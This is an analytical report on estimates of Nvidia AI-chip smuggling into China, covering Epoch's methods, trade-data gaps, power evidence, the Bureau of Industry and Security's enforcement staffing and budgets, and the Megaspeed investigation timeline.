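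For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of dealers to 20 to 200 because there was less reporting. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the United States had blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

In each run of the simulation, Epoch varied each dealer's sales separately and also moved all the dealers' sales up or down together. If the sales had varied only independently, high figures for some dealers would usually have cancelled out low figures for others, making the range for the whole market unrealistically narrow. The dealer calculation gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

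### Blending the two answers

Epoch combined the two results by averaging simulated values from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate because it has firmer case data. The combined estimate of 660,000 is still much closer to the 700,000 that received less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

As a made-up example, suppose each method is equally likely to give 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, so both have a median of 600,000. If we average each of the nine possible pairs of answers, the median of those averages is 1 million, because a high value raises a pair's average much more than a low value lowers it.

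Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two methods rarely both produce extreme estimates in the same run. This would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but some of the evidence overlaps. Five of the dozen cases on the diversion list are also part of the evidence on dealers, and Supermicro servers appear repeatedly in the Financial Times report on the Chinese market. Epoch says it cannot tell how many of those servers were the ones in the indictment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

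### How the other estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist considered a second route in their estimate for 2024. Smugglers might set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending between 40% and 99% of them on to China. They thought there was a 20% chance that this was happening on a large scale alongside the ordinary dealers. Their final median was about 140,000 chips. In an October 2023 paper, they had given a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their median rose more than tenfold after journalists began finding large deals.

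Grunewald and Fist had one rough cross-check, a search of three Chinese websites that found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for chip listings. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist treated the search mainly as proof that a market exists, because some listings were probably fake and the largest deals would not be advertised.

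ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch's comparison of the three is as follows:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
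| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

(Medians of skewed distributions do not add up, so the yearly figures do not sum to the totals.)

Epoch's cumulative total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, so most of the difference comes from their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch has the better evidence, since the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025 and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled model.

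The rough agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the analysts borrowed from one another. In its acknowledgements, Epoch thanks the CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for their comments.

An estimate from November 2026 also counts rented chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. In ChinaTalk's figures, the share is 52%, or about 1.48 million of 2.8 million H100e, and most of that 1.48 million is rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, also put rented foreign compute at about 1 million H100e for 2026. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but made that forecast in October, before BIS issued its rule on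 remote access.

Grunewald also relays a claim from The Information that could change all of these totals. Two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than all the cases on Epoch's list combined and about half of Epoch's estimated total. It is unclear how many of these chips the list already includes. If most are not on it and were smuggled before 2026, a smaller share of smuggling had come to light by April than the size of the list suggested.

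### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Analysts can use trade statistics to check for smuggling even when no smuggler has been caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch, Juniewicz compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting.

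Smuggling could produce such a gap if only one side lies. The exporter in Malaysia has a reason to disguise the goods, but the importer is not breaking Chinese law by selling them and may describe them correctly. In October 2026, Malaysia reported intercepting AI-chip servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If that shipment had reached China, Malaysia's statistics would have counted it as components, while China's might have counted it as servers.

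If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, with the prices and mix of chips Epoch assumed for Supermicro, it would come to about 180,000 H100e. That much compute passing through one country would be more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate, which makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

Such a mismatch can arise without smuggling, though. China records where goods were made, not where they were last shipped from. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Freight charges and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next also create mismatches, but these are normally small, and here one figure is six times the other.

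Nanos and colleagues calculated a high average price for Malaysian and Indonesian servers, but the price rose sharply in 2026, so their average is weaker evidence about the two years that Juniewicz examined.

The gap could also understate smuggling. By the same rule, China should record a Taiwanese-made server as coming from Taiwan even if smugglers moved it through Malaysia, so the $3.8 billion would not include it. If the importer repeated the exporter's false description, the server would not appear in either country's figures.

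### Chips named in procurement and shipping records

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings for individual transactions involving restricted Nvidia chips. According to C4ADS (2026), Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of the chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. The researchers also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

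The universities paid an average of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, and everything C4ADS found would total about 500. That is roughly 0.1% of Epoch's chip total.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that a document named explicitly. Its search would miss a shipment that a smuggler declared as "electric components". The study is useful because some of its evidence comes from the buyers. A university's purchase record is good evidence that the chips were meant for use in China, which is often the hardest part of a case to establish. But nobody knows what fraction of purchases leave such a record, so the 500 chips cannot be scaled up to a national total.

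### Power and satellite images

AI chips use a lot of electricity, so analysts can check whether a place has enough power for the chips that companies say are there. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts. With the rest of the server included, an eight-chip Nvidia server can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which brings the total to nearly 130 megawatts. Cooling and other losses might add a fifth, raising it to about 150 megawatts.

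Comparing the power that chips need with local data-centre capacity is most useful for ruling out locations. A company in Bangkok called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total. One little-known firm is very unlikely to have been running them all there. The servers could still have gone to another country or sat in a warehouse, so the power figures support the prosecutors' account but do not prove that the servers reached China.

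SemiAnalysis measures the total in power. Nanos and colleagues say that its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, which use more power but are much faster, they would number about 700,000, equivalent to 1.75 million H100s (H100e). Both figures are well above Epoch's median, though SemiAnalysis published its claim in December 2026 and Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check the underlying data because SemiAnalysis sells it by subscription and much of it comes from private sources.

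Commercial satellite images can help analysts estimate how much power a data centre might use. A 150-megawatt site is hard to hide because it needs an electrical substation, rows of cooling units and usually backup generators. An analyst can use the number and size of the cooling units to work out roughly how much heat the building can remove, and so how much computing equipment it could support.

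The images do not show what that equipment is. A 150-megawatt building could hold 100,000 H100s, or about 70,000 B200s, which together would have nearly twice the computing power. It could also hold Huawei chips, ordinary servers or racks not yet filled. Smugglers can also avoid large sites. Epoch's list includes a purchase of 2,400 H100s, which would need less than four megawatts and would fit into an existing data centre without visible construction.

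Analysts who add up known sites will miss much of the stock. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared national computing capacity using Epoch's database of large AI computing clusters, which covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. It treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the database's coverage of China is so limited.

Blackwell chips leave traces in model weights, but the traces do not show where the chips are. Researchers found these traces in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but some of the developers may have used overseas data centres.

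### How much of the evidence comes from governments

Most of the case data in Epoch's estimate came from government action. The Supermicro indictment accounts for half of the compute on the list. The entry for the Texas company Hao Global comes from a plea deal, and the head of Aperia is on trial in Singapore, where he has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg publicized Megaspeed's missing chips, but Nvidia had carried out the audit at the US government's request. These four cases make up more than nine tenths of the 282,000 H100e. Cases that rest mainly on reporters' interviews with dealers and buyers account for about 9,000 H100e, or 3%.

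Public estimates are not an independent test of what the government believes. Epoch's total might match a classified one partly because both relied on the same investigation. If investigators had missed a whole route into China, Epoch's list would probably have missed it too.

The dependence also means that public estimates can jump when no chips have moved. Without the Supermicro case, the same midpoints and 25% detection rate would give a diversion total less than half as large. An analyst working in February 2026, a month before the arrests, would have had to make the estimate without that case, even though the servers had already gone and officials had been looking into them for some time. A careful analyst might have assumed a lower detection rate to compensate, but could not have known how much lower it should be.

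The dealer calculation is worth keeping because it depends less on governments, even though its numbers are less certain. It relies on what dealers tell reporters, and a dealer looking for customers may exaggerate.

In the war in Ukraine, outside researchers managed without indictments because they could examine the chips inside Russian weapons that soldiers had recovered. Grunewald and Fist note that nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over evidence, and that Chinese citizens who helped foreign researchers would risk retaliation from the authorities.

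Occasionally someone finds the hardware itself. After reporters found banned Nvidia chips at a data centre in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte checked the servers' serial numbers. On 30 November 2026 it said it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The shipments fall within the period that Epoch studied, but they became public seven months too late for its list.

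## How much does a shortage of enforcement staff limit detection?

Epoch had to guess what share of diverted chips is detected, and the real share depends partly on how many people are looking. In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators at home and 12 export control officers abroad, whose work includes end-use checks. They cover every product BIS controls, including firearms and fracking equipment as well as AI chips.

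The bureau's leaders say this is far too few. Their figures come from budget requests and prepared testimony, which they wrote to get more money. Accounts of stalled investigations come mostly from anonymous former officials. Audits by GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general are more independent, though neither body set out to measure chip smuggling.

### Caseloads and budgets

The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 19 leads per agent, on top of the 23 or 26 cases, in its budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10.

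BIS asked for 193 more agents to bring its own average into that range, which would be just about enough for its existing cases. At 23 cases each, 150 agents have about 3,450 cases, or about 10 each among 343 agents. But new agents would also open new cases. If a third of the outstanding leads became cases, the average would be about 13.

It is hard to tell whether 193 was the right number. When GAO asked BIS for the analysis behind its staffing needs, BIS did not provide the model it said it had used. BIS had last done a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. There is fairly good evidence that agents are overloaded, but very little evidence for any particular staffing target.

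Congress gave BIS much less than the $303 million the agency wanted for 2026. The House bill included the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but a Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final act provided $235 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee.

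| | BIS budget | Enforcement positions | Officers abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the increase (fiscal 2024; mid-2025 for officers abroad) | $191 million | 247 | 12 |
| Requested for fiscal 2026 | $303 million | 473 | 30 |
| Fiscal 2026 after Congress acted | $235 million | 299 | 25 |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $450 million | 669 | 65 |

Enforcement gained 52 positions for 2026, less than a quarter of the 226 it had sought. The last two rows combine budget figures with Kessler's July 2026 testimony. The target of 30 officers abroad also appears in Kessler's June 2025 testimony, according to Axios.

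Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* says the 2027 request would add 1,077 positions at BIS. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, says only that BIS is seeking 1,077 positions, without specifying whether all of them would be new.

The number must be the total number of BIS positions. Kessler's testimony gives 370 new enforcement positions and 38 for technical experts, and the request includes 40 more for investigating whether imports threaten national security. Subtracting these 448 new positions from the total leaves about 630 existing ones. That is close to the current count of 637, since BIS had 585 positions in 2024 and has since gained 52 in enforcement.

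The largest item is nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million. The committee approved the bill on 13 May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026) reported, and sent it to the full House. Committee approval does not fund BIS, and the House also backed the full request the year before.

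### Positions and people

At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant, so it employed about 533 people. By April 2026 it had lost 101 of them, or 19%, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, TTNews' reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that took the figure from the government's personnel office.

That leaves about 430 people. By then Congress had funded about 630 positions, so roughly a third were empty. Some of the gap is normal, because the new money had only recently arrived and hiring takes time. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 staff by July. Meeting that goal would have returned BIS to about its 2024 size.

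It is unclear whether BIS met the goal. Kessler's July testimony gave the number of positions but not the number of people in them.

The 19% fall is also a poor measure of how many agents left, because most of it was probably outside enforcement. Bloomberg separately found that nearly a fifth of the 218 staff in Export Administration, the licensing side of BIS, had left, as had about half of a roughly 85-person office that restricts risky foreign technology. Those departures total about 80, but they can't simply be subtracted from the overall fall of 101, which is a net figure that includes new arrivals.

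Losing licensing staff can still slow investigations. Before prosecutors can charge someone with exporting a chip without a licence, a specialist usually has to determine that the chip needed one. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff making these determinations for about 150 investigators. The bureau made 3,411 determinations in 2023, which would be about 100 for each of the 33. The same specialists also testify at trials and help agents obtain warrants.

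### Where a lead waits

A lead may begin with a bank's report, a tip from a manufacturer or an odd pattern in export declarations. It then waits for an agent who already has more than 20 cases. The shortage of agents matters most at this stage, because a lead that nobody investigates leaves no public trace.

An open case can also move slowly. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened the Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, at least four months later. Agents carried out an end-use check the following month. The statement does not explain the gap before the records request, and the agents may have spent that time on other parts of the case.

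Later delays depend on prosecutors and courts. In October 2023 a man who claimed to represent a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, according to court documents summarised in Townhall's *Donald Trump Understands Real Power* (2026). Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors charged him and two others in March 2026, 29 months after the order.

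A shorter case shows that smuggling can continue after agents find it. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta detained chips a man named Hsu was trying to export. The Wire China reports that he then switched to warehouses around New York, where investigators allege that workers relabelled Nvidia chips with a fake company name. Prosecutors allege that the ring sent $160 million of chips to China between October 2024 and May 2025, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. An indictment followed in December.

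The detention also alerted the people involved. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that one defendant discussed inventing a story to get detained equipment released. More agents might have found the New York warehouses sooner, but they would have done less to shorten the months of work with prosecutors, who sometimes wait so they can identify more of a network.

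These delays make it hard to judge the effect of recent hiring from recent indictments. An agent who joined in summer 2026 may not contribute to a public chip case until 2027 or 2028.

### How much end-use checks cover

According to GAO, BIS carried out 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. The 2026 budget request reports just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries for the previous fiscal year, an average of 24 per country. These totals cover all controlled goods, and BIS does not say how many checks involved AI chips or took place in Southeast Asia.

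In mid-2025 the 12 officers worked from ten cities, and Singapore was the only one in Southeast Asia. Since every city had at least one officer, Singapore had three at most. If officers carried out all 1,440 checks, they averaged 120 each, so three could do roughly 360 a year across the region. The real average per officer is lower, because agents who travel from the United States carry out some of the checks.

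Nobody has published a list of the sites that hold controlled chips, so the share that BIS visits is unknown. As a rough comparison, BIS processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in 2023 and approved about 85% of them, or some 32,000. Its 1,509 checks equal about 5% of those approvals. Coverage of AI servers could be higher if BIS gives them priority, or lower because many servers went to countries where buyers did not need a licence.

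Having few officers limits detection less if they choose the right sites to visit. Suppose 1,000 companies receive controlled servers, 50 of them divert the servers, and BIS can make 50 visits. If BIS chose companies at random, it would visit 2.5 diverters on average, and doubling the number of visits would raise that only to five. With perfect information, it could visit all 50 diverters without any extra visits.

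Real targeting is somewhere in between. The Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments to check, how officials document results and rate compliance, and whether BIS completes enforcement actions against possible violators. Staff shortages may have contributed to all of these problems, but better selection could improve detection even without more officers.

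BIS agreed with four of the inspector general's six recommendations. The inspector general considers another already implemented and has asked the bureau to reconsider its position on the last.

End-use checks are least useful in China itself, because they need the government's cooperation and start from a declared sale. A data centre in China that bought smuggled chips will not appear as the buyer on any exporter's paperwork. Even unlimited access for the BIS officers in Beijing and Hong Kong would therefore leave a large gap.

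### Reading the case count

If investigators find few smuggling cases, there may be little smuggling or they may not be looking very hard. The number of cases is the number of schemes multiplied by the share that investigators find, and outsiders see only the result. These made-up figures show how misleading it can be:

| Situation | Smuggling schemes | Share found | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
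| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Smuggling doubles while agents leave | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| BIS hires agents and smuggling stays the same | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| BIS hires agents and some smugglers give up | 60 | 50% | 30 |

Smuggling has doubled in the second row with no change in the number of cases, and has fallen by 40% in the last row even though the number of cases has risen by half. A minister who judged the policy by the number of cases would therefore misjudge it in both rows.

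The bureau's enforcement activity seems to have grown roughly in line with its staffing. GAO reports that enforcement positions rose by 44% between 2013 and 2024. End-use checks rose by 46% between 2013 and 2023, and a combined count of charged cases and preventive actions, such as seizures and warning letters, rose by 32%. During those years the United States greatly expanded its controls on Russia and China, which should have created many more violations to find. This is weak evidence because each comparison uses only two years, but it is consistent with the bureau finding about as many violations as its staff have time for.

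The same problem affects open-source estimates such as Epoch's, which assumes a detection rate of about 25%. Suppose smuggling stays at 500,000 H100e while extra agents raise the real rate to 40%. Investigators would then uncover 200,000 H100e, and an analyst who still divided by 25% would get 800,000 and wrongly report a large rise in smuggling.

BIS could reduce this uncertainty by choosing some sites at random. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen buyers of AI servers and found servers missing at five, the true share of buyers with missing servers would probably be between 2% and 11%. The visits would use about 7% of a year's checks, and most would go to honest companies, which is hard to justify when officers are short of time.

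### Whether staff is the main constraint

In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the bureau's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), told Congress that violators take advantage of its small staff, but he also blamed low penalties. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

The fixed amount hardly matters for AI servers, because twice the sale's value is higher for any sale above $187,000, and a server with eight Blackwell chips costs more than that. The limit for a $170 million order would be $340 million. Higher penalties could still deter large companies. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, recently paid the legal maximum of $252 million. But a smuggler's shell company with no assets is unlikely to pay either amount.

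Former employees instead say that the department's leaders held cases back. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported former officials' claims of "chaos", micromanagement and failure to act on evidence. On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that investigators had turned to the FBI because of interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

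Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to a story excerpted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

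Other press accounts support this. Several people told Bloomberg that Lutnick often wanted the final say and had delayed matters ranging from chip licences to staff travel, which agents need for checks abroad. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Megaspeed inquiry moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and mentioned Kessler's permission.

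Some of these accounts may share sources, and a person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and that the description of Lutnick's role was false. But if the former officials are roughly right, hiring twice as many agents in 2025 would mostly have produced more stalled cases.

Two weeks before the second CBS report, the Justice and Commerce Departments had defended their record in the joint statement on Megaspeed, saying that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This is good evidence that enforcement did not stop altogether, but it doesn't disprove the former employees' account. Dozens of other investigations could have stalled while these six succeeded, particularly if agents took some of their cases to the FBI. The departments also don't say how many of the six began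 before 2025.

The statement also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in penalties over the Biden administration. Kessler's figures show that this compares 2025, when penalties were $324 million, with 2024 alone, when they were $16 million. In 2023, also under Biden, BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million. One large settlement can greatly change a year's total, so penalties are a poor measure of how much smuggling BIS detects. The largest recent penalties Kessler listed were for manufacturing equipment and chip-design software.

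Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters supports this with figures for fiscal 2025, when enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. This is a good argument for a larger budget, but relying on it could lead agents to pursue established companies that can pay rather than shell companies that move chips.

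The rules limit what agents can do, however many there are. FDD points out that Chinese companies operating in the United States can freely buy advanced chips, so an offence begins only when someone tries to export them. Agents also could not have found violations in the large overseas rentals that were lawful before the November 2026 rule.

Weak data systems probably limit detection too, although the evidence is less direct. GAO found information about foreign buyers scattered across classified and unclassified systems, but it was studying licence reviews, not criminal investigations. BIS requested only $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its technology. An agent with 23 cases has little time to search several databases by hand, so better software could have some of the same effect as new staff.

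The bureau also depends heavily on what companies notice. In its 2026 budget request, it says that enforcement needs information from all sources and "especially the help of U.S. industry and academia". Company checks can fail, as when dummy equipment allegedly fooled auditors in the Supermicro case. This weakness is partly a reason to hire more officers, who could carry out more independent inspections.

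Staff shortages probably limit how many small and medium-sized schemes BIS finds, since each agent has so many leads waiting. They mattered less for detecting the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which dominate Epoch's list, because BIS noticed both with the agents it had. But a list of known cases is biased evidence, because it leaves out any large scheme that BIS missed for lack of staff.

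## Who knew what, and when, in the Megaspeed case?

BIS was investigating Megaspeed at least nine months before the first major newspaper story about the company. Even so, neither the US government nor Nvidia has published a count of how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, ended up in China.

US prosecutors had brought no charges by 1 December 2026, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without an indictment, outsiders depend on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, the Singapore government's public position, and testimony from Nvidia's chief executive and its top lawyer. Most other details come from press accounts, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

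### A small company with billions to spend

Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. It started with very few resources and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Chinese technology company Alibaba agreed to be its main customer, and Megaspeed borrowed billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips.

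The timing of Megaspeed's change in ownership also looks suspicious. In October 2023 the United States blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a newly registered Singapore company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that. Because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, suppliers could ship to it without a licence.

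Grunewald recounts that New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership had raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

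Megaspeed's ownership matters because it could make the sales unlawful even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. A company with its real headquarters in China would have needed a licence for each purchase. If Megaspeed was truly Singaporean, it could generally rent its chips to Alibaba lawfully, and only chips it moved into China would be a problem.

### The two timelines

The official dates below come mainly from the joint statement that Commerce and the Department of Justice issued on 16 November 2026. The events of late 2024 and October 2025 come from Teter's testimony.

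| Date | What officials and Nvidia did | What the public could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation; late in the year it checks past deliveries, and US authorities ask Nvidia for records | — |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for a broad set of sales records | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is no evidence of AI chip diversion to China |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang; Justice then takes the lead | — |
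| October 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, on Teter's account | The New York Times reports suspicions that Megaspeed smuggled chips |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia audits Megaspeed at the US government's request | Bloomberg reports at least $4.6 billion of imports |
| October and early November 2026 | — | Reports appear about suspected spying and Nvidia's contacts with Commerce |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their timeline | The public learns when the investigation began |
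| December 2026 | Huang and Teter testify | The Senate questions Huang in public, and House committees release Teter's transcript |

The joint statement does not say in which month of 2024 the investigation began. Even if it began in December, Commerce was nine months ahead of the New York Times. Commerce says it noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring but does not describe the activity.

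Teter testified that US authorities had already sought records on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators were therefore active for at least part of the time between the opening of the case and the records request of May 2025.

Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on Nvidia-based hardware from June 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Much of the hardware probably reached Megaspeed after the Commerce Department had become suspicious.

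The government could have stopped more of these sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not banning them, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026). Investigators sometimes have a good reason to let trade continue, since a ban would warn the people they are watching. But BIS agents had interviewed Alice Huang in person by June 2025, so secrecy was no longer much of a reason to hold off on a ban.

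### When Nvidia stopped selling

The joint statement says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter disputes that date. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), he testified that he ordered the block in October, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff fully inspect a site in Malaysia. He said Nvidia had never given the US government the June date and that officials might have read it in the press.

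Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, gave senators the June date the day after Teter's interview, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Two days earlier, he had told House members that he could not confirm when the sales stopped.

Teter's account is more convincing. He gave the order himself, he was under oath, and the later date makes his company look slower to act. If he is right, the government's main public account of the case is off by four months on a basic date. Teter's block came in the same month as the New York Times story, though he said the reason was the refused inspection.

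Whichever date is correct, the block did not stop Megaspeed's imports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards. That sum would buy about 11,000 chips at $70,000 each, or 23,000 at the average price of Megaspeed's earlier purchases. If Bloomberg counted from June, some of these chips may have arrived before Teter's October order.

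McGuire explains that the rest could have come from other companies that had bought Nvidia chips, since Nvidia's list covered only its own sales. One possible source is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and because it operates in the United States, companies could sell it chips without a licence.

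### The call to the head of BIS

In 2025, BIS agents were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau. YAC News, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times, says the instruction came weeks after Teter phoned Kessler. The agents were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department.

In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department asked BIS to pause its investigation and later took it over. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc 2026) summarises the New York Times report of these events.

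This sequence is suspicious, but as YAC News points out, it does not show that the call caused the instruction. There is also an innocent explanation for the pause, since prosecutors often ask another agency to stand back when they begin a criminal case. A Commerce official says Kessler told the agents to follow normal procedure and never ordered them to pass anything to the company. Nvidia says Teter wanted to offer information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

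One stated purpose of the joint statement was to correct inaccurate reporting, but the statement did not identify any inaccurate report or mention the call, the instruction or the pause. It said only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction or whether it slowed the investigation.

The instruction could have made it harder to count the chips, because agents needed serial numbers and sales records from Nvidia, and sending each request through a political appointee would take time. But there is no public evidence that the instruction kept them from getting any particular record, and Nvidia still carried out its audit for the government later that year.

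### The missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's audit located about 86,000 of them but did not find the other 50,000 or so, about 37%. Bloomberg reported that the imports were worth at least $4.6 billion. At the implied average of about $34,000 per chip, the missing chips would have cost about $1.7 billion.

Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government permitted those sales in December 2025. If smugglers moved all 50,000 missing chips into the country, this one customer would have supplied more chips than the whole licensed H200 trade. The 50,000 chips, which Epoch estimated at about 111,000 H100e, equal about 4% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

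*Co stało się z 50 tys. czipów Nvidii?* (Nawalany, 2026), a Polish summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that documents given to US officials lacked information on about 50,000 chips. Chips that Nvidia failed to locate are not necessarily in China, since they could have been in warehouses that nobody had yet visited. Teter testified that when Megaspeed refused access to the Malaysian site, it said a Malaysian government inspection prevented Nvidia's staff from opening crates there.

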